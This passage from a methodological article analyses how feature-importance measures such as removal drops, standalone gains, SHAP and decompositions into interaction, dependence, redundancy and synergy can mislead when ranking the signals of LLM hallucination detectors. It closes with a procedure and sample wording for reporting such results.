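When the AND classifier's signals agree in two thirds of the answers, each signal's removal drop and standalone gain are both 1/9. The best additive approximation, $-\tfrac{1}{6} + \tfrac{1}{2}A + \tfrac{1}{2}B$, contradicts the conclusion a reader would draw from these equal values, that the signals neither cooperate nor overlap.

| A | B | Share of answers | Probability of hallucination | Additive approximation | Remainder $h$ |
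|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1/3 | 1 | 5/6 | +1/6 |
| 1 | 0 | 1/6 | 0 | 1/3 | −1/3 |
| 0 | 1 | 1/6 | 0 | 1/3 | −1/3 |
| 0 | 0 | 1/3 | 0 | −1/6 | +1/6 |

(The −1/6 isn't a possible probability, but this doesn't matter for the calculation.) Among the answers with A = 1, those with B = 1 are twice as common as those with B = 0, so the remainders average to zero, as they should. The other rows and columns work the same way. The variance of the remainder is

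$$\tfrac{2}{3} \cdot \tfrac{1}{36} + \tfrac{1}{3} \cdot \tfrac{1}{9} = \tfrac{1}{18}$$

For the dependence part, the covariance of A and B is 1/12. Each has a weight of ½ in the approximation, so the covariance term in $D$ is 2 × ¼ × 1/12 = 1/24. Knowing A changes the probability that B = 1 by a third, and hence B's expected contribution by a sixth. That gives a variance of 1/36 × ¼ = 1/144, and the same again for predicting A's contribution from B. The total is 1/24 + 1/72 = 1/18. The removal drop of A is therefore

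$$\tfrac{1}{9} + \tfrac{1}{18} - \tfrac{1}{18} = \tfrac{1}{9}$$

Interaction and dependence each amount to half of the standalone gain, and neither is visible in the drop.

König and colleagues' cancelling dataset has two normally distributed features with a correlation of 0.5, and the outcome is $X_1 + X_2 + \sqrt{6}\,X_1X_2$. Each feature alone explains half of the variance, and together they explain all of it. The interaction and dependence parts are each 26% of the variance. Of the dependence part, 19 points come from the covariance and 7 from the features predicting each other.

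Partial cancellation is probably more common, and it is also misleading. In another of their examples, two study habits agree for three quarters of the students, and either habit is enough for full marks. Each habit explains 9 units of variance alone and has a removal drop of 6. The drop is smaller than the standalone gain because dependence takes away 6 units and interaction adds 3, but the difference looks like simple overlap.

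Subset scores alone can't separate the two parts, so nobody can use CrossHallu's tables to split its removal drops. The drops are also measured in AUROC, which is a separate obstacle.

Correlations between columns also don't establish whether features are redundant. König and colleagues give an example of two two-digit numbers that always share their first digit, where the outcome is the sum of their last digits. The numbers have a correlation of 0.99, but the dependence part is zero because the shared digit doesn't affect the outcome. Similarly, two features of a hallucination detector could both grow with answer length without being redundant, if length doesn't predict hallucination.

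On real data, they predicted quality ratings for 6,496 wines from ten chemical measurements, using ten-fold cross-validation. Residual sugar had one of the two largest LOCO values, but little of it was standalone gain. Sugar makes wine denser, and sugar and density have opposite effects on quality, so each masks the other's effect unless the model has both. Citric acid was one of the best single predictors, but its LOCO value made it look irrelevant, mainly because volatile acidity could replace it. A table of removal drops would have misled the reader about both sugar and citric acid. Phi4-mini and the exam example showed the same two patterns. The paper plots the wine values but does not print them.

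### Unique, redundant and synergistic parts

Ontivero-Ortega, Faes and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing high-order effects in feature importance via predictability decomposition*, draw the lines elsewhere. They also use squared error, and they look at how much a feature reduces it when added to different subsets of the others. Let $L_\varnothing$ be the reduction when the feature is used alone, $L_{\min}$ the smallest reduction over all subsets, and $L_{\max}$ the largest. Then

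$$\text{unique} = L_{\min}, \qquad \text{redundant} = L_\varnothing - L_{\min}, \qquad \text{synergistic} = L_{\max} - L_\varnothing$$

The three parts sum to $L_{\max}$, which may not equal the removal drop. If a feature is most useful alone and least useful when added after all the others, its removal drop is just the unique part.

"Synergistic" here means that a feature becomes more useful alongside other features, whatever the reason. Ontivero-Ortega and colleagues illustrate this with an outcome that includes the product $d_1 d_2$ of two independent inputs and a variable $a_1$ that the model doesn't see. Two other inputs, which the model does see, have correlations of 0.5 and 0.3 with $a_1$ and −0.5 with each other. The first explains 25% of the variance of $a_1$ on its own, but adds 56 percentage points to what the second explains. Their method classifies the 31-point difference as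 synergy, just like the effect of the product, although these two inputs don't interact. König and colleagues would put the 31 points under dependence and the product under interaction.

The small examples from earlier show how much the two schemes differ. All numbers are for squared error, and a positive dependence contribution increases the removal drop.

| Case | Standalone gain | Removal drop | Interaction | Dependence | Unique | Redundant | Synergistic |
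|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XOR, either signal | 0 | 0.25 | +0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Exact copy, either signal | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | −0.25 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Exam, review session | 0 | 0.75 | 0 | +0.75 | 0 | 0 | 0.75 |
| AND, signals agree in 2/3 | 0.111 | 0.111 | +0.056 | −0.056 | 0.111 | 0 | 0 |

The review session looks like XOR in the last three columns, and the AND classifier looks as if its signals were unrelated. This is unavoidable because the unique, redundant and synergistic parts depend only on subset scores.

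In exchange, the method identifies a feature's partners. The subset that produces the minimum contains the features that can replace it, and the subset that produces the maximum contains those that make it more useful. For the wine data, Ontivero-Ortega and colleagues used plain linear regression and also found synergy between density and residual sugar. A linear model can't represent an interaction, so this synergy must come from dependence, which agrees with König and colleagues' explanation.

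With many features, trying every subset takes too long. Ontivero-Ortega and colleagues instead add one partner at a time, and stop when a shuffled version of the next partner would change the result about as much. On the datasets they analysed, this gave the same results as the full search. The results would be less reliable on a test set as small as CrossHallu's, which has 193 answers, because the smallest of several noisy differences tends to be too small and the largest too large. Noise alone therefore creates some apparent redundancy and synergy.

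### What each method costs

The counts below apply to comparisons of three or more groups, with one training run per classifier, and exclude the classifier with no features. Using six random seeds, as CrossHallu does, would multiply them by six.

| Method | Classifiers to train for $n$ groups | 3 groups | 7 groups | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removal drop | $n + 1$ | 4 | 8 | How much worse would the detector be without this group? |
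| SAGE | 1 | 1 | 1 | How much does the group reduce this fitted detector's loss, averaged over all orders? |
| Shapley values with retraining | $2^n - 1$ | 7 | 127 | How much does the group add on average, if it could join at any point? |
| Interaction and dependence | $3n + 1$ | 10 | 22 | Why does the removal drop differ from the standalone gain? |
| Unique, redundant and synergistic, full search | $2^n - 1$ | 7 | 127 | Which other groups can replace this one, and which make it more useful? |

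For a detector with three feature groups, the seven classifiers that give the Shapley values also give the unique, redundant and synergistic parts. Separating interaction from dependence takes only three more classifiers, all additive. Alansari and colleagues had already trained the seven for every detector in CrossHallu. If they had also recorded squared errors, three more short training runs per detector and seed would have shown why Phi4-mini's hidden states perform so well alone and why removing them reduces performance so little.

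## What the cases share and how to report importance

The five classifier studies differ in what they removed and how they measured importance. The last column is a judgement based on the published numbers, because none of the studies separated interaction from dependence.

| Study | Features removed | Retrained? | Metric | Other importance measure | Likely cause of the disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
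| CrossHallu, Alansari and colleagues | Every combination of three groups | Yes, with fixed settings | AUROC | Shuffling, averaged over seeds and datasets | Dependence, the curve of AUROC, noise in the smaller gaps |
| TPA, Lu and colleagues | One source at a time, with its 18 features | Not stated | F1 | SHAP plots of the top ten single features | Different units, dependence through the shared sum |
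| BEACON, Bera and colleagues | Sets of features, down to a detector with four | Apparently | AUROC | XGBoost gain in percent; average or total not stated | Dependence among the entropies, a reversed sign |
| PCIB, Bhatt | Three derived features together | Yes | AUROC | Method not stated | Dependence by construction, noise from 200 answers |
| Neoantigens, González | Gene, then gene and HLA | Yes | Balanced accuracy | Mean absolute SHAP as a share of the total | Gene weights fitted to noise |

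The features depend on one another in four of the five rows, mostly because the researchers summarized the same tokens or samples several times or calculated one feature from another. Lu and colleagues and Bera and colleagues both concluded that signals matter in combination, but neither study tested this.

Only Alansari and colleagues and González removed the same units whose importance they also measured in the full model.

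### Matching the question to the measurement

Much of the apparent conflict goes away once a developer decides what the ranking is for.

| Question | Measurement |
|---|---|
| Which group can we stop computing? | Removal drop after retraining, next to the cost saved |
| Which group should we compute if we can afford only one? | Standalone gain |
| What does this fitted detector rely on? | SHAP for its outputs, shuffling for its score |
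| Do the groups replace or strengthen one another? | Scores for all subsets |

Wang and colleagues tested ten internal features, each as the only input to a classifier. They call this an ablation study, but they removed nothing from a larger detector, so the results are standalone scores. On HaluEval answers by Llama-2-7B, the hidden state has an accuracy of 0.76 and the lookback ratio 0.75. In their preliminary timings, the lookback ratio took about 36 times as long per token. A developer with limited compute and similar data would choose the hidden state. The scores don't show whether adding one of these features would improve a detector that already has the other.

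Reports of standalone scores should also include the score with no features, which Wang and colleagues leave out. On news summaries, the lookback ratio alone has an accuracy of 0.83 and the hidden state alone 0.74. These accuracies fit the published recalls only if roughly three quarters of the test items had no hallucinations. A classifier that flagged nothing would then have an accuracy of about 0.75, and the hidden state would not improve on it. In balanced accuracy, the lookback ratio scores 0.805 and the hidden state 0.745.

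In *TriLens*, Yang, Gong and colleagues (2026) added their signals in sequence. At each layer, they converted the attention output, the feed-forward network output and the running vector into token probabilities. They then recorded the entropy of each set of probabilities, which measures how spread out it is over tokens. Their ablation covered three language models on four benchmarks, for 12 comparisons.

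The ablation starts with the running vector's entropies, and adding the attention and feed-forward groups together raises AUROC by 4.1 points on average. Removing only attention from this three-group detector lowers AUROC by 1.7 points, and removing only the feed-forward network lowers it by 1.2. The two drops sum to less than the joint gain in all 12 comparisons, as one would expect under AUROC even without redundancy. Every detector in the ablation includes the running vector, so the study covers only four of the seven non-empty subsets of groups and has no removal drop for the running vector and no Shapley values.

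Yang and colleagues then added a fourth signal, the disagreement between the attention and feed-forward outputs within a layer. It raised AUROC by at most 0.006, but this gain was measured after including three groups that may already contain most of the signal's information. They also tested a related signal, the difference between each layer's token probabilities and the final layer's. Alone, it gives an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.89, but adding it to the three entropies changes AUROC by less than 0.001 on average. The same signal would therefore look strong in a study like the one by Wang and colleagues and worthless in an ablation table.

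Removing a feature saves only the computation that no other feature needs. BEACON calculates two entropies from the same 20 samples, so removing one of them saves no requests. In TriLens, a single run of the language model supplies all three feature groups, so dropping one saves some arithmetic at each layer but not the run.

### When the fitted detector relies on position

Nath, Basu and colleagues (2025), in *HALLUSHIFT++*, extended a detector to models that describe images. They split each description into chunks, such as an object or an adjective with its noun, and predict whether each chunk is hallucinated. In their feature ranking for one model, the chunk's position in the description scores 0.2142, followed by the number of chunks at 0.0309. The highest-scoring measure of the model's uncertainty reaches 0.0175. They don't specify how they calculated these scores, though the caption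 describes them as contributions to accuracy.

The paper's explanation is that hallucinations tend to appear in particular places in a description. This is plausible, since a model that has named the main objects may start to invent details. But two features of the study could also make position rank highest.

The published procedure labels an object as hallucinated if it doesn't match the image's annotations. People who annotate a street scene mention the bus and perhaps the driver, but not every bag on the pavement. If a description begins with the bus and ends with a real but unannotated bag, the last chunk is wrongly labeled as hallucinated. Nath and colleagues also mention manual verification, so it's unclear how many of these errors remain.

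The other is how the features are defined. The formulas for mean uncertainty and repetition use all the tokens in a description, although the notation elsewhere applies the features to single chunks. If all the internal features are the same for every chunk in a description, only a chunk's position and word count can distinguish sound chunks from hallucinated ones within it. Position would then rank first almost regardless of what the internal features contain.

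The size of the improvement over the older detector adds to the suspicion. AUROC rises by 17 to 38 points on image descriptions but by only 0.9 to 2.8 points on text questions.

A quick first check would be to train a detector on position alone. If it performed nearly as well as the full detector, the next step would be to compare a sample of late chunks with the images rather than the annotations. Retraining without position would also show how well the internal features, the paper's main subject, detect hallucinations without it.

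SHAP and shuffling can't settle this. They would correctly report that the detector relies on position, whether position predicts hallucinations or missing annotations.

None of the four measurements shows what causes hallucination, either. Low attention to the documents might lead a model to make things up, or hard questions might cause both the low attention and the hallucination. Removing a column from a detector can't show which is true, because it leaves the language model unchanged. To find out, a researcher has to change the language model's computation and see whether its answers change. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment by Gema and colleagues in which disabling the attention heads that retrieve information from the context made the model hallucinate more.

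### Rankings that change with the sample

In *RoSHAP*, Xiang, Shi and colleagues (2026) simulated 600 examples with 1,000 features, only ten of which were related to the outcome, and trained XGBoost on them. When they ranked the features by SHAP using a single train-test split, five of the ten were in the top 12, but the feature with the strongest signal had a SHAP importance of zero. (They write that there were four in the top 12, but their table has a fifth in 12th place.)

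They then drew new training samples from the data 1,000 times, with replacement, refitted the model each time, and calculated SHAP values on the examples left out. Their score for a feature is

$$\text{RoSHAP} = (1 - P_0)\,\frac{m^2}{s}$$

where $P_0$ is the share of refits in which the feature gets zero, $m$ is the median of its total absolute SHAP value in the other refits, and $s$ is the standard deviation over the refits. By this score, eight of the ten signals were in the top 12. Ten refits did just as well on that count, which makes the method affordable for small classifiers.

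The single split probably makes ordinary SHAP look worse than it usually is. The strongest signal never got zero importance in the 1,000 refits, so the run chosen for comparison, where it did, is unusual. But the instability also appears in real data. On 72 leukaemia samples with 7,129 gene measurements, three splits gave three different sets of top genes, although all three models classified their test samples perfectly. Many genes can separate the two kinds of leukaemia, and each model needs only a few.

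Much the same is true of hidden-state data with thousands of values per answer and only a few hundred labelled answers. I would trust a SHAP ranking of feature groups from such data more than a ranking of single columns, because credit that moves between two similar columns often stays within the same group.

A stable ranking is also limited evidence. In González's shuffled-label control, the feature gene got about the same large share of the importance with shuffled labels as with real ones, and a feature like that could rank first in every refit.

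### Rankings that change with the dataset

Dubanowska and colleagues compared ReDeEP with a rule that ignores the answer. ReDeEP is an earlier detector based on the conflict between documents and feed-forward networks, an approach that TPA was meant to broaden. The RAGTruth dataset combines question answering, summaries, and texts written from structured data, and the rule flags every answer of the third kind. On RAGTruth answers by Llama-2-7B, the rule has an AUROC of 0.7119, compared with 0.7325 for ReDeEP and 0.7458 for a second version of ReDeEP.

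The rule works because Llama-2-7B hallucinates in 86% of the texts written from structured data, but in 52% of the answers to questions and 46% of the summaries. Within each task, ReDeEP's AUROC is 0.40 for structured data, 0.64 for questions and 0.58 for summaries. A logistic regression on the model's activations also recognized the structured-data task without error, so a detector that has the activations can easily learn the shortcut.

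A feature can rank first here because it reveals the task, as with BEACON's mixture of benchmarks. TPA's features come from the same dataset, and its parts of speech could plausibly reveal the task too. Calculating every subset score within each task and then averaging across tasks would remove this effect from the ranking.

The detectors also did badly on new data. A logistic regression trained on RAGTruth had an AUROC of 0.80 on that dataset but only 0.51 on SQuAD, a question-answering dataset, and ReDeEP scored 0.52. Both of these low scores are close to chance (0.5), so the features contribute hardly any performance that could be ranked.

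Rankings can change before performance disappears completely. Wang and colleagues trained classifiers on single features of news summaries by Llama-2-7B and tested them on other datasets:

| Feature | News summaries | Natural Questions | HaluEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lookback ratio | 0.83 | 0.66 | 0.54 |
| Hidden state | 0.74 | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| Joint token probability | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.56 |

The joint probability of the answer's tokens ranks last of the three in-domain, second on Natural Questions (real queries to Google), and nominally first on HaluEval, where none of the three is very useful.

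Yang and colleagues report much better transfer, with a mean AUROC of 0.848 across pairs of different benchmarks, compared with 0.907 within a benchmark. One possible reason is that the language model in their study reads finished answers instead of writing them. Wrong answers from another source may have low probability under the model in similar ways on every benchmark, whereas a model's own mistakes may not have low probability at all. Their features could also be better. Testing the same entropies on RAGTruth, separately for each task, would help distinguish these explanations.

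### A procedure for reporting importance

The steps below assume that training the classifier takes little compute compared with running the language model, as is true for all the hallucination detectors here.

1. Choose the groups, the metric and the data split before training. Columns that come from the same samples, or from one another, belong in one group unless the comparison between them is the point. For PCIB, that would put uptake and entity-focused uptake together.
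2. Score every subset if there are few groups. That means eight scores for three groups and 128 for seven, including the score with no features. With more groups, train the full detector, each group alone, and the detectors that lack one or two groups.
3. Tune each classifier separately on validation data, with the same number of attempts for each.
4. Print the sum of the removal drops beside the total gain, so that nobody reads the drops as shares. Save squared errors as well, because splitting a drop into interaction and dependence requires them.
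5. Give an interval for each difference that covers both the test answers and the random seeds.
6. For SHAP, state which model it explains, the background data, the output scale, and how the values were combined. Repeat it over at least ten refits, and add a shuffled-label control for any column with many categories.
7. Report what a simple rule based on the task or the answer's length can achieve, and repeat the main comparison on a second dataset.

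With four groups or fewer, the shorter design in step 2 already includes every subset, so it doesn't reduce the number of classifiers. With seven groups it takes 36 classifiers instead of 127, and with ten it takes 66 instead of 1,023. Removing pairs reveals when two groups can replace each other, but not when three groups carry the same signal, because one of the three always remains.

Step 3 matters because a fixed network isn't neutral when the number of inputs changes. Alansari and colleagues kept one network with the same settings throughout so that differences in performance would come from the features. But in a control experiment, Yang and colleagues entered the running vector's entropies three times, which adds no information. AUROC hardly changed with a logistic regression, but with their neural network it rose in all 12 comparisons, by 1.2 points on average and by 2.8 at most.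 The network probably learned faster from three copies in the fixed number of training rounds.

In the same experiment, replacing one set of entropies with all three raised AUROC by 5.2 points. Copies alone gave nearly a quarter of that gain, so most of it came from the information in the added sets. But a one-point removal drop, which is common in this literature, could come entirely from the change in the number of inputs. Filling the empty slots with copies of a remaining group is an easy way to check for this.

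For the interval in step 5, save the score that each detector gives to each test answer. Draw a new test set of the same size from the answers, with replacement, and draw $K$ seeds from the $K$ available in the same way. Then calculate

$$\Delta^* = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k}\bigl[A_k^*(\text{full}) - A_k^*(\text{without } i)\bigr]$$

where $A_k^*$ is the AUROC on the new test set of the detector trained with seed $k$. Both detectors must get the same new test set. After 2,000 repetitions, the middle 95% of the $\Delta^*$ values is the interval. If several answers share a document, draw whole documents. None of this requires retraining, but it doesn't cover the choice of training answers. Refitting on resampled training data, as Xiang and colleagues do for SHAP, would cover that as well.

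González already meets most of step 6. Its SHAP values explain the predicted probability, use 50 background rows, and treat each of the seven original columns as one player, so credit isn't split among the 173 gene names. The explained model is the configuration that the selection procedure chose most often. These details let a reader work out why gene ranks so high.

### Wording the result

Authors can often keep an interesting finding and lose only the part that their measurements don't support. Yang and colleagues conclude that their ablation rules out disagreement between attention and the feed-forward network as redundant. A supported version is:

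> Adding disagreement to a detector that already had the three entropies changed AUROC by −0.002 to +0.006 across 12 comparisons. The ablation did not include a detector that used only disagreement.

Bera and colleagues write that their top three features "account for 30.2% of predictive power". But no one removed those three features together. They could write:

In an XGBoost model with all 31 features, three entropy features accounted for 30.2% of the gain. On the same mixture of seven benchmarks, a detector with four features had an AUROC of 0.7795, compared with 0.7885 for all 31.

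For Nath and colleagues, who call the location of content "highly predictive of hallucination", the sentence has to mention how the labels came about, and they would need to add the name of their importance measure:

> Chunk position had by far the highest importance in our detector for Llama-3.2-11B-Vision. Some of this may reflect real objects that appear late in a description and are missing from the annotations.

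Alansari and colleagues describe hidden states as the most informative and transferable feature group. For Phi4-mini, the supported version takes a paragraph:

On Phi4-mini's answers to Arabic TruthfulQA questions, hidden-state features were the best single group, with an AUROC of 73.6. Retraining the full detector without them lowered AUROC by only 0.7 points, too small to distinguish from zero on 193 test answers. The three removal drops sum to 7.8 points, while the total gain is 27.6. On this dataset, attention and probability features together can largely replace hidden states. We did not separate interaction from dependence, and these results do not show that changes in the hidden states cause hallucinations.
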